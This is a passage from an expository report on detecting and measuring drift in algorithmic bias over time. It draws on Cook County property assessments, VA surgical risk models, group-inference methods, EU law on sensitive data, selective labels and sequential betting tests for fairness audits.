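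Liu's main measure is the price slope, which shows how the ratio of assessed value to sale price changes as the sale price rises. If the slope is zero, cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio on average. If it is −0.46, a home that sells for 1% more has a ratio about 0.46% lower, so owners of cheaper homes pay tax at a higher rate. Even unbiased valuations produce a somewhat negative slope, because a home that happens to sell for an unusually low price looks over-assessed. Changes in the slope are therefore more informative than its level.

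The slope can change while the assessments stay the same. Suppose an assessor values one home at $120,000 and another at $400,000 in a year when they would sell for $100,000 and $500,000. The ratios of assessment to sale price are 1.2 and 0.8, so the cheaper home's tax rate is 1.5 times the other's. Three years later, the homes would sell for $150,000 and $550,000. The ratios are now 0.80 and 0.73, so the cheaper home's rate is only 1.1 times the other's.

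Something similar happened in the county's South suburbs. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. From 2017 to 2020, while the 2017 assessments were in force, the price slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.06, but Liu doesn't give one for the change. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the change would be about 0.08, as large as the change itself. It is probably smaller because the same townships contribute to both estimates, but this change alone is weak evidence of drift.

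The comparison between neighborhoods is more convincing. When Liu used only neighborhood averages, the slope moved from −0.23 to −0.05, a change of more than twice its standard error by the same rough calculation. Faster price growth in cheap neighborhoods should produce this change.

Drift sometimes worked against the owners of cheaper homes. In the South's next three-year cycle, the overall slope fell back slightly, from −0.36 to −0.39. In the North suburbs, it went from −0.21 to −0.30 between 2022 and 2025, a change of about 2.7 standard errors. This was the best-supported change in the overall slope, and it was for the worse. The mix of homes sold also varies from year to year, so price growth may not explain all of these changes.

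### One valuation system in three markets

Drift makes it harder to judge whether a new model is fairer than the old one. Until 2018, Cook County valued homes with simple regressions for each township and undocumented manual adjustments. It then developed a countywide model that adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The new model also uses much more detailed location data. The county introduced it in Chicago in 2021, the North suburbs in 2022 and the South suburbs in 2023.

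Liu estimated the effect by taking the change in a region's price slope at its revaluation and subtracting the change in other regions over the same period. This difference-in-differences design isolates the effect of the new system if the slopes would otherwise have moved in parallel. The Chicago estimate uses 176,567 sales of single-family homes between 2018 and 2022.

| Region and year | Average valuation error, previous revaluation | Average valuation error, new model | Effect on price slope (standard error) |
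|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | 40.0% | 28.0% | +0.216 (0.037) |
| North suburbs, 2022 | 17.1% | 15.9% | +0.042 (0.029) |
| South suburbs, 2023 | 26.7% | 26.7% | +0.007 (0.033) |

Chicago's slope had been −0.43 in 2020, so the reform removed about half the disparity. The change appeared in the first quarter and lasted through the two years Liu followed. It lowered the assessment of a $200,000 home by about 19% relative to that of a $543,000 home. If the whole adjustment went to the cheaper home, its owner would save about $660 a year. Owners of expensive homes appealed their assessments more often and more successfully, but the estimate hardly changed when Liu used post-appeal values.

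The standard errors make the Chicago result look more certain than it is. They treat the county's 38 townships as separate cases, but the county introduced the model by region, and there are only three. Liu therefore prefers a bootstrap designed for small numbers of units. This method estimates uncertainty by repeatedly perturbing the data, and it gives a p-value of 0.03 if the analysis accounts for the racial makeup of neighborhoods and 0.08 if it does not.

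The model had little to correct in the North, where the old values were already fairly accurate. For the South, Liu argues that rising prices in cheap neighborhoods had removed part of the disparity before the model was introduced. But the overall slope was about −0.39 in both Chicago and the South just before their reforms, so the explanation depends on separating differences between neighborhoods from differences within them. By 2023, price growth had eliminated the South's disparity between neighborhoods. The remaining disparity was among similar homes in the same neighborhood, which is harder to reduce and partly reflects random variation in sale prices.

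The three deployments also differed slightly. In 2021 the Chicago system included an extra step that adjusted groups of predictions to prevent this kind of disparity. The county later dropped that step, and Chicago's 2024 revaluation still kept about seven tenths of the improvement, so the step can't account for all of it. The county had also changed its data and review procedures, and Liu can't separate the effects of those changes from the model's.

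Home price is not a protected trait, and the evidence on race is weaker. Before the reform, homes in Chicago neighborhoods with larger Black and Hispanic populations had lower assessments than homes that sold for the same price elsewhere. This difference shrank after the reform, but the bootstrap p-value is 0.12, and a similar change occurred in the South's 2020 revaluation, before the new model.

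### When the operator updates the model

The South's 2023 revaluation also shows how an update can introduce a new error. The model learned from sales during a boom. Based on resales of the same homes, prices in the cheapest South suburban neighborhoods rose 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, but only 4% in 2023. The new assessments were too high where prices had risen fastest. Measured on the same 2023 sales, the price slope was −0.43 with the new values and −0.39 with the old ones. In Chicago, where prices in cheap neighborhoods kept rising, the model undervalued the fastest-growing neighborhoods, which lowered their owners' tax bills. Liu could not obtain the county's internal predictions, so this account of the error is plausible but unproven.

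Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, compared updated models with unchanged ones over a much longer period, using records of 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to the hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. The models followed the structure of the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator and did not use race as an input. The researchers then ran the models on records from 2014 to 2023 and checked every quarter for gaps between Black and white patients and between women and men.

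Each model ran in two versions. One stayed as it was in 2013. For the other, software monitored calibration across all patients and triggered an update when calibration got worse. The updates adjusted the predicted probabilities without rebuilding the model. Over the ten years, the mortality model had two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. The updates' effects on the gaps varied.

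| Model, metric and groups | Gap without updates | Gap with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its initial size |
| Mortality, accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy, women and men | Widened | No detectable difference from the unchanged model |
| Pneumonia, accuracy, Black and white patients | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved for both groups |
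| Readmission, accuracy, Black and white patients | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia, calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stable, so wider than in the unchanged model in later years |

A wider gap did not always mean that a group was worse off. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and held steady for women, which narrowed the gap. The updates improved predictions for men more than for women, so the gap widened again, but women don't appear to have lost anything.

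At the start, all three models were 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate for women, who had fewer complications. But among patients who went on to have the complication, the share that the model caught was lower for women than for men, by about 14 points for readmission and 18 for pneumonia. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have thought the models served women better.

Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many metrics without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01 to compensate. They made only two group comparisons because quarterly samples of patients of other races were too small. Women accounted for only 9% of the operations, so the results for women were less precise. A statistically significant trend in a gap may still be small. Because the researchers worked from stored records, they could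 not tell whether any gap would have changed a patient's care.

Auditors can easily misjudge whether an update narrowed a gap between groups, even when they run the old and new models on the same people. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, trace one error to the habit of measuring a gap's size and ignoring its direction. If an old model has a true positive rate of exactly 50% in both groups, and the new one has rates of 50% and 55%, the update has created a gap of 5 points.

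If the auditor tests 500 qualified people from one group and 2,000 from the other, the old model will usually appear to have a small gap by chance, even if it has none. These errors would cancel out over many audits if the auditor recorded which group each gap favored. If the auditor records only the size of the gap, the errors average about 2 points. The auditor then subtracts this false gap from the new model's gap and finds, on average, an increase of only 3 points. Averaging ten such audits makes the result more consistent but does not correct the underestimate.

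Ceross and Zhu also point out that an update can shrink a gap by making results worse for the group that had been better off. They want auditors to report each group's results as well as the difference between them.

### How large the changes are

Researchers tend to study drift where they expect to find it, so their results can't show how often it is large enough to matter. Liu's data partly fill this gap for one county, where the overall price slope moved by less than 0.02 in three of eight three-year cycles, by 0.03 to 0.06 in another three, and by 0.08 to 0.09 in the other two. The largest movement was less than half as large as the effect of Chicago's reform.

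In credit scoring, *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports modest changes. The racial gap in selection rates ranged from about 1 to 3 percentage points across the test years, and the gap in true positive rates from about 1 to 8 points. The changes were greatest in 2020 and 2021, when the data simulated a recession. The 14-point gap that opens in the hiring example is much larger.

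Broader tests suggest that some drift is normal. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* reports that when a model performs worse in a new setting, the decline is rarely uniform across subgroups. *Is It Still Fair?* examined 11 algorithms on five datasets, including seven designed with fairness in mind, and concluded that changes in data over time are not trivial. But test datasets are not a representative sample of systems in use. To estimate how often serious drift occurs, researchers would have to follow such a sample over several years, including systems whose operators had no reason to suspect a problem.

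### When decisions change the data

A system's decisions can also affect the data it later receives. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this a feedback loop, classifies such loops by the part of the decision process they alter, and argues that many fairness methods fail over time because their designers assumed the system would stay the same. In a special case, the loop arises when people strategically change their behavior in response to the system.

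The hiring example could develop such a loop. Suppose people in group B hear how few of them get interviews, and some of the qualified ones stop applying. If the group's qualified share falls from 30% to 20%, the impact ratio drops to the second employer's 0.53, which may discourage still more people. Equalized odds holds throughout if the screener would have scored the qualified people who left the same as those who remain, so an employer that tracked only error rates would miss the loop.

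Predictive policing is a common example. A model sends officers to places where police have recorded a lot of crime, and the officers record more crime there because they are present to see it. If the model learns from the new records, it may send more officers to the same places. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran several algorithms in a simulation of Baltimore and found that racial and neighborhood gaps changed at different speeds.

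The gaps usually changed most slowly under a long-term version of kernel density estimation, which maps crime by smoothing out the locations of past incidents. The gap between neighborhoods in their share of police changed more slowly under this algorithm than under any other in 75% of the scenarios, and the racial gap in police share did so in 50%. However, an algorithm can start with a large disparity and keep it, so a slow change doesn't mean the gap is small. The simulation also can't establish how fast the gaps would change in the real city.

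Other loops may take generations. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models competition for limited places, as in college admissions. Choosing only the top candidates magnifies a small difference between groups, and families pass the resulting advantages on to their children. If members of the leading group also help one another, the other group can eventually lose all access. Adding college places could reduce the effect. The result is theoretical, with supporting simulations. A single college that checked its admissions for a few years might see only a small and fairly stable gap.

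Feedback can also make a good model look bad. Davis, Walsh and Matheny warn that successful treatment distorts the records that hospitals use to check and update their models. If doctors respond to a warning and prevent a complication, the record shows a high-risk patient who stayed well, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Suppose doctors act on warnings more often for white patients than for equally sick Black patients. White patients would then appear to be at lower risk in the records, and a model retrained on those records could underestimate the risk to future white patients who need the same treatment.

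## What must be recorded before bias can be tracked

An operator can notice these changes only if it stored the necessary data at the time of each decision. Commercial monitoring tools generally record a model's inputs and predictions (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, *FairCanary*, 2022). Operators can use these data to follow the model's overall behavior, but they need a fuller record to compare groups or check accuracy.

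| Field | What the operator can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Rerun a revised model on past applicants, or compare similar applicants from different groups |
| Score | Check calibration, or compare how scores are spread within each group |
| Decision | Calculate selection rates, the impact ratio or any error rate |
| Model version | Calculate any metric for one version alone, or compare an update with its predecessor |
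| Threshold | Tell a change in the passing score from a change in the applicants' scores |
| Human override | Calculate separate selection and error rates for the model and for the staff |
| Group membership | Calculate any gap between groups |
| Later outcome | Calculate true and false positive rates, equalized odds or calibration |

The record has to cover rejected applicants as well as successful ones.

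Model versions and overrides are easy to neglect because they don't appear in the formula for any metric. Suppose the first employer replaces its screener halfway through a month. The old version passes 45% of both groups, and the new one passes 45% of group A but 31% of group B. If equal numbers apply in each half, group B's rate for the month is 38%. The impact ratio for the month is 0.84, above the four-fifths line, although the version now in use has a ratio of 0.69.

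Recruiters' overrides can also hide a gap in the screener's decisions. If the screener passes 450 people from group A and 310 from group B, and recruiters reinstate 90 of group B's rejected applicants, the final ratio is 0.89. An employer that stores only final decisions won't see the screener's gap until recruiters stop correcting it.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

An operator can ask people which group they belong to, look it up in other records, or infer it. Asking is usually the most accurate method, but the law may limit it. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes how US credit-card and car-loan companies must show that they don't discriminate by race, but generally may not ask applicants their race except in a voluntary question used only to check compliance.

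People can also decline to answer, and when the operator asks can affect who does. Suppose the employer sends its survey after the screener has made its decisions, and everyone who passed replies but only half of those rejected do. Group A's apparent selection rate is then 62% instead of 45%, and group B's is 47% instead of 31%. The missing replies raise the impact ratio from 0.69 to 0.76. Asking at the time of application avoids this error, but some answers may still be missing, a problem that also affects New York City's mandatory audits.

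Linking to other records can fill some of the gaps, but the match may fail for people who have moved or changed their names. Those records may also cover the wrong people. An employer's personnel files, for example, include only the people it hired, so they can't show how many members of each group applied.

The best-known inference method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the US consumer finance regulator has used to look for racial gaps in lending. It starts with each group's share of the population. It then multiplies that share by how common the person's surname is within the group, and by the proportion of the group that lives in the person's neighborhood:

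P(group, given surname and place) ∝ P(group) × P(surname, given group) × P(place, given group)

The last step scales the results so that they add up to 100%. With invented figures for one applicant, the calculation is:

| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 80% | 20% |
| Members with this surname | 1 in 1,000 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Members in this neighborhood | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
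| Relative weight | 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 4 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Probability | 25% | 75% |

Multiplying in this way assumes that, within a group, people's surnames have no connection with where they live.

### How inference distorts a gap

Analysts often use these probabilities to assign each person to a group, choosing the group whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. Chen and colleagues use a hypothetical lender and two neighborhoods to show how badly this method can fail. The richer neighborhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. If the analyst knows only the applicants' addresses, the threshold puts everyone in the richer neighborhood in group A and everyone in the poorer one in group B.

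Suppose the lender approves everyone in the richer neighborhood and nobody in the poorer one. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points, but the analyst finds a gap of 100 points. The errors don't cancel out, because the members of group B who got loans are exactly the ones the analyst counts in group A.

Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in both groups. An approval in the richer neighborhood then adds 0.7 to group A's total and 0.3 to group B's. The table shows the results of both methods for this lender, for the paper's second example, and for a variant of that example in which the lender favors group A.

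| Lender's policy | Approved in richer area (A, B) | Approved in poorer area (A, B) | True gap | Gap by assignment | Gap by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbors alike | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favors B among neighbors | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favors A among neighbors | 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

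Weighting gives the exact gap when the lender treats neighbors the same regardless of group. It understates the gap when the lender favors group A among neighbors, which is the kind of discrimination an auditor would most want to find.

Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include applicants' self-reported race. The public data omit names, so they inferred race from the census tract alone. Assignment overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. The lower threshold did better only because two errors partly offset each other, so it might not do better elsewhere. BISG supported a $98 million fine against a car lender, and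 the case was controversial partly because other studies had found that the method exaggerates gaps.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxies alone generally can't identify the true disparity, even with a better formula. In the second row of the table, the analyst knows that the lender approved 73 people in the richer area and 27 in the poorer one. Group B could have received anywhere from 3 to 57 of those 100 approvals, so the gap could be anything from 94 points in group A's favor to 14 points in group B's. An operator that infers applicants' groups should at least ask a sample of them for their actual group and check how far the disparity calculated from their answers differs from the inferred one.

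### What EU law allows

European Union data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. A company may need this data to find out whether it is discriminating. Van Bekkum (2024) examined this conflict under the original AI Act in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. Article 10(5) of that act let the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market, use such data to correct bias.

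The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and created a broader permission in a new Article 4a. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The permission now also covers deployers, such as an employer that uses a screener it bought, and AI systems that are not high-risk. The use of the data must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and six conditions apply:

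- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job effectively.
- The operator limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymization.
- Only authorized people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the operator controls and documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The operator deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
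- The operator's records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

To use the permission, deployers and providers of systems that are not high-risk must also be looking for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. The article specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as in the feedback loops described earlier. It does not oblige these organizations to look for bias, but providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for it. For employment systems, that duty now starts on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the amendment's preamble indicates that providers may use the permission earlier to prepare.

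The deletion rule fits a single correction better than continuous monitoring. An employer that fixes a bias in March has to delete the group data it used, so it can't later use the March applicants to compare how another version of the model treats each group. It could presumably keep anonymous totals, and collect new data from later applicants if it can show that collecting it is also strictly necessary. The ban on access by other parties could also complicate an outside auditor's work.

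### Outcomes that arrive late

Measuring error rates and calibration also requires outcomes, which can take years to be known. A borrower may default in the last month of a five-year loan, so the outcomes of loans made in 2026 won't all be known until 2031. By then the lender will probably have replaced the model.

The lender can get an earlier warning by counting defaults in the first year. It should compare loans of the same age, since a group with newer loans has had less time to default. But early defaults may not predict later ones equally well for both groups. If 3% of each group default in the first year, but 6% of group A and 10% of group B default within five years, the first-year figures will show no gap.

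### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the hiring example, the outcome is never observed for rejected applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a judge who detains a defendant never finds out what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the system's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

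An operator can't avoid the problem by analyzing only the people it accepted. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that the gap in true positive rates between groups is always zero among accepted people. Every qualified person among them was accepted, so the rate is 100% in every group.

The certificate case from the hiring example shows how little can be learned from the remaining data. The screener passed 310 people from group B, of whom 260 were qualified, and rejected 690. The true positive rate could therefore be anywhere from 27%, if all 690 were qualified, to 100%, if none were. The actual rate was 52%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies more generally what such incomplete data can reveal about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

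To get a single figure, the employer could train a second model to predict the missing outcomes. The errors of that model then enter the fairness measurement. Valdrighi and colleagues show that, for each group,

estimated qualified share = true qualified share + *r* × *e*

where *r* is the share of the group the system rejects and *e* is the average error of the predictions for those people. Suppose the second model learned from earlier hires that people without the old certificate are rarely qualified. It predicts that only 60 of the 690 are qualified, when 240 are. The product *r* × *e* is −0.18, so the estimated qualified share is 32% instead of 50%. The employer then calculates a true positive rate of 260 ÷ 320, or 81%. Group A's rate is 80%, so a real gap of 28 points has disappeared.

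Another method is to give more weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones. This works only if the system has accepted some people of each kind. Valdrighi and colleagues combine data from every earlier version of the decision policy, since an older version may have accepted people the current one rejects. In partly simulated tests, their algorithm was about as fair as one with access to all the true outcomes.

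Lenders don't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and they have studied this problem for decades because it costs them money. In a simulation in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), about 1.4% of the loans a new model approved went bad when it was tested on previously accepted borrowers, compared with about 21% among new applicants. The paper's remedy starts with a rough estimate of each rejected applicant's risk, such as the current model's score. It then fills in the missing outcomes at random many times, according to those risks, and averages the results.

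The study checked the method against loans that Monedo, a consumer lender, had approved at random. AUC is a standard measure of how well scores separate good borrowers from bad ones, and the method cut the typical error in estimating it from 0.123 to 0.011. Weighting the accepted borrowers gave no better an estimate than ignoring the rejected ones. The study measured accuracy for all applicants together, so a lender would still have to check whether the method works equally well for each group.

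Staff overrides make these corrections less reliable. If staff turn down applicants because of court judgments that are not among the model's inputs, accepted and rejected people who look identical in the data may carry different risks. Recording the reason for each override would reduce the problem.

### Measures that need no outcomes

Selection rates avoid the problem altogether, and an operator that stores scores can learn more from them without waiting for outcomes. Ghosh and colleagues rank the members of each group by score, divide each group into equal bins, such as tenths, and compare the bins:

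gap in bin *b* = average score of group A in bin *b* − average score of group B in bin *b*

Comparing the groups' scores, and not only their selection rates, can reveal a difference that the current threshold hides. In one illustration, about 95% of both groups get the favorable result at one threshold, but at another, 60% of one group and 90% of the other do. An operator that compared only selection rates would discover the difference only after changing the threshold.

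However, the scores, like selection rates, can't distinguish the certificate case from the one where a rival firm hired away qualified applicants, because group B's scores would fall in both.

### Accepting some applicants at random

The most direct way to get the missing outcomes is to accept a few people whom the system would reject. In the certificate case, 240 of group B's 690 rejected applicants were qualified, compared with 60 of 690 in the rival-firm case. If the employer hired 35 of the rejected applicants at random, it would expect about 12 good employees in the first case and three in the second. That would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart, but the employer would also expect 23 to 32 bad hires.

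Kim's objection that biased supervisors would also underrate the random hires fully applies here. Kim accepts that randomness can improve predictions about which online ads people will click, but doubts that judges would release defendants at random or that banks would lend that way. Supervisors also must not be able to guess that members of some groups are more likely to be random hires, which is a real risk if the employer takes more people from group B to learn about them faster.

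The numbers support Kim's point about highly selective jobs. If only 1% of rejected applicants are qualified, 35 random hires from among them will include no qualified person about 70% of the time. The employer would need about 2,300 random hires from each of two groups to distinguish reliably between one in which 1% are qualified and one in which 2% are.

The objections are weaker for loans, since repayment depends less on a supervisor's opinion, and Monedo's trial shows that at least one lender was willing. They are also weaker when the employer offers interviews instead of jobs. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested a more targeted method on past applications to a Fortune 500 company. Its exploring model chose applicants by the highest plausible estimate of their chances, so it favored the person it had less data on when two people had the same predicted chance.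 The paper compared this model with a standard one that chose the applicants with the best predicted chances.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the company had not interviewed everyone the models chose. Being hired also depends on the interviewers' judgment, so Kim's worry about biased measurement remains. The exploring model does not choose applicants at random, so the results for those it chooses can't directly show how many of all the rejected applicants were qualified. Li and colleagues also simulated changes in applicants' potential over time and found that exploring models learned more effectively, which is useful for a system subject to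 drift.

The company assigned applicants to initial screeners at random, and some screeners were more lenient than others. The applicants that lenient screeners let through did no worse than those that strict screeners let through, which suggests that the strict screeners were not picking out better people. An employer can make this comparison only if it records who reviewed each application.

### How many decisions a small group needs

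Even complete records may contain too few people. Suppose an employer wants a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap and detects a real gap 80% of the time. For selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of applicants it needs from each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a difference between rates of 45% and 35% requires 373 people per group. Detecting a difference between true positive rates of 80% and 70% requires about 290 qualified people per group, or 580 applicants per group if half are qualified, and the employer must know all their outcomes. These figures assume a single check at the end of the period. An employer that checks every month needs a sequential test to avoid extra false alarms.

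The numbers get worse when the employer combines traits. Suppose 1,000 people apply each month, 600 of them white and 150 Black. In each group, half are women, and a third of the women and a third of the men are over 40. The employer selects 45% of the comparison group.

| Group and comparison group | Applicants per month | Time needed to detect a ten-point gap | Smallest gap detectable in one month |
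|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white applicants | 150 and 600 | 1.5 months | 12 points |
| Black women and white men | 75 and 300 | 3 months | 17 points |
| Black women over 40 and white men aged 40 or under | 25 and 200 | 8 months | 25 points |

For small groups, the adaptive test that Ferrara proposes switches to Bayesian methods, which express the uncertainty better but can't supply the missing applicants.

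The employer can't safely skip combinations of race and sex either. Suppose equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply, and the screener passes 50% of white women and Black men but only 30% of white men and Black women. The pass rate is 40% for each race and each sex, so separate audits by race and by sex would show no disparity.

Collecting data for longer increases the sample size but can make a recent change harder to detect. If a ten-point gap for Black women over 40 opened halfway through the eight months, the average gap for the whole period would be about five points. Detecting a five-point gap takes about four times as many applicants as detecting a ten-point gap.

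## How to detect a change without false alarms

An operator with good records still has to decide when a gap is large enough to need attention. Frequent checks catch a real change sooner, but every check is another opportunity to mistake random variation for bias.

### The cost of checking repeatedly

Suppose an employer tests its screener every month at the usual 5% significance level, using only that month's applicants. If the screener selects both groups at the same rate, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms in a year of twelve tests is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54%, so the employer has a 46% chance of at least one.

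It could instead add each month's applicants to the earlier ones and test the whole set again. Successive tests then share most of their data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they never stop. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), someone who keeps testing until a result is significant can have a false alarm rate of 100%, given enough data. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which people chose at random between invented political candidates. An ordinary 5% test, repeated after every ten people from the 100th to the 2,500th, gave a false alarm in about 35% of the surveys. A sequential test gave one in fewer than 5%.

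Software that monitors a model's inputs has the same problem. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. A common measure, the population stability index, sorts each variable into bins and compares the share of records in each bin with the share in older data. It raised a false alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days when there were 200. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an index of about 0.18 for each variable, close to the usual alarm level of 0.2.

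The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the planned tests. Each of twelve monthly tests would then use a level of 0.42%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between selection rates of 45% and 31%, the employer needs about 185 applicants from each group at the 5% level and about 320 at the 0.42% level. The employer also has to fix the number of tests in advance, which is awkward for a system with no planned end date. Singh writes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms from several other detectors, but the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without it.

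### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a sequential test that an auditor can check after every decision. They imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the system is unfair. For the hiring screener, the procedure is:

1. Choose the stake, λ, which is the fraction of current wealth to bet on group A.
2. Take the next decision from each group, counting a pass as 1 and a rejection as 0.
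3. Multiply the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ × (A's result − B's result).
4. Raise the alarm if wealth has reached 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For 5%, this is $20. Otherwise, return to step 1.

With a stake of 0.29, wealth rises by 29% if only the applicant from group A passes and falls by 29% if only the one from group B does. It doesn't change if both pass or both fail.

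When the two selection rates are equal, a gain and a loss are equally likely, so each bet is fair. Gamblers who make only fair bets can't finish with more than the original $1 on average, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. Suppose they stop when they reach $20. If more than 5% of them got there, their money alone would bring the average above $1, since nobody's wealth can fall below zero. So at most 5% can ever reach $20, a result called Ville's inequality.

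The argument holds for any number of bets, so the employer can check the results after every pair, stop early or continue for years. The selection rates don't have to stay constant either. If a recession lowers both by the same amount, the bets remain fair.

In the running example, the screener now passes 45% of group A and 31% of group B. If the two applicants in a pair are unrelated, the possible results are:

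| Result for the pair | Probability | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Only A passes | 0.45 × 0.69 = 31.05% | 1.29 |
| Only B passes | 0.55 × 0.31 = 17.05% | 0.71 |
| Both pass or both fail | 51.9% | 1.00 |

Because wealth multiplies, its growth is easiest to follow in logarithms. The average growth per pair is

0.3105 × ln 1.29 + 0.1705 × ln 0.71 = 0.0207

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, so wealth reaches $20 after about 3.00 ÷ 0.0207, or 145 pairs. If 250 people from each group apply every month, this takes about two and a half weeks. The number of pairs needed can vary a good deal by luck, but the alarm would sound within 300 pairs in about nine runs out of ten.

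Applicants don't arrive in pairs, so the employer can wait until it has a new decision from each group before it bets. If several decisions have accumulated for one group by then, it bets on their average.

### Choosing the stake

The stake of 0.29 is best for this gap, but the employer doesn't know the gap in advance. If group B's rate had fallen only to 38%, the best stake would be 0.14, and the alarm would take about 600 pairs. A gambler who staked 0.29 on that smaller gap would be betting too much, and their wealth would not tend to grow.

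Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake with the Online Newton Step algorithm. The stake starts at zero, and after each pair the algorithm moves it toward the group that has been passing more often, in steps that get smaller as results accumulate. The algorithm uses only past pairs, which keeps the next bet fair, and never stakes more than half of current wealth. A negative stake is a bet on group B, so the employer doesn't have to guess which group the screener favors.

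Learning the stake takes time, so the alarm will usually come later than the ideal 145 pairs. The first pair with different results, for example, sends the stake straight to its limit of one half. The paper proves that, for a gap of Δ, the average number of pairs before an alarm is at most a constant multiple of

(1 ÷ Δ²) × ln(1 ÷ (Δ² × α))

Halving the gap therefore makes the wait a little more than four times as long. The formula is less useful for predicting the actual wait, because the constants in the proof would allow a wait of about 50,000 pairs for the 14-point gap.

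Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to find out how often chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one. They used data on credit defaults, income and health insurance. The uncorrected permutation test occasionally detected bias faster than the betting test, but only with a false alarm rate of about half or more. A corrected version kept false alarms down on stable data but was nearly always slower than the betting test. That correction was severe, because it halved the significance level with each batch of data, so the twelfth batch would have to be significant at 0.0012%. The comparison shows that the betting test is better than misusing ordinary tests, but it is weaker evidence of how the betting test ranks among sequential tests.

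### When the change comes late

A screener may be fair for months before it changes, and a gambler who has been betting since release will have lost money by then. At a stake of 0.29, one win and one loss turn $1 into 92 cents. After 1,000 fair pairs, the gambler would typically have less than a billionth of a dollar. If the 14-point gap then opened, the gambler would need about 1,200 more pairs to reach $20.

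An adjustable stake avoids most of this loss because it stays near zero while there is no gap. But it responds slowly when a gap appears, because the long fair record outweighs the new evidence. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) gives a formula for this dilution in a related test. By that formula, if a change follows 1,000 ordinary observations, the test's estimate of the change after another 100 observations is on average about 9% of its true size. Chugg and colleagues prove that their test will still detect a lasting gap, but their bound allows a longer delay after a longer fair period.

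The gambler can avoid the problem by starting again with $1 whenever wealth falls below that amount. In Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, the rule is

new wealth = result of the bet × the larger of old wealth and 1

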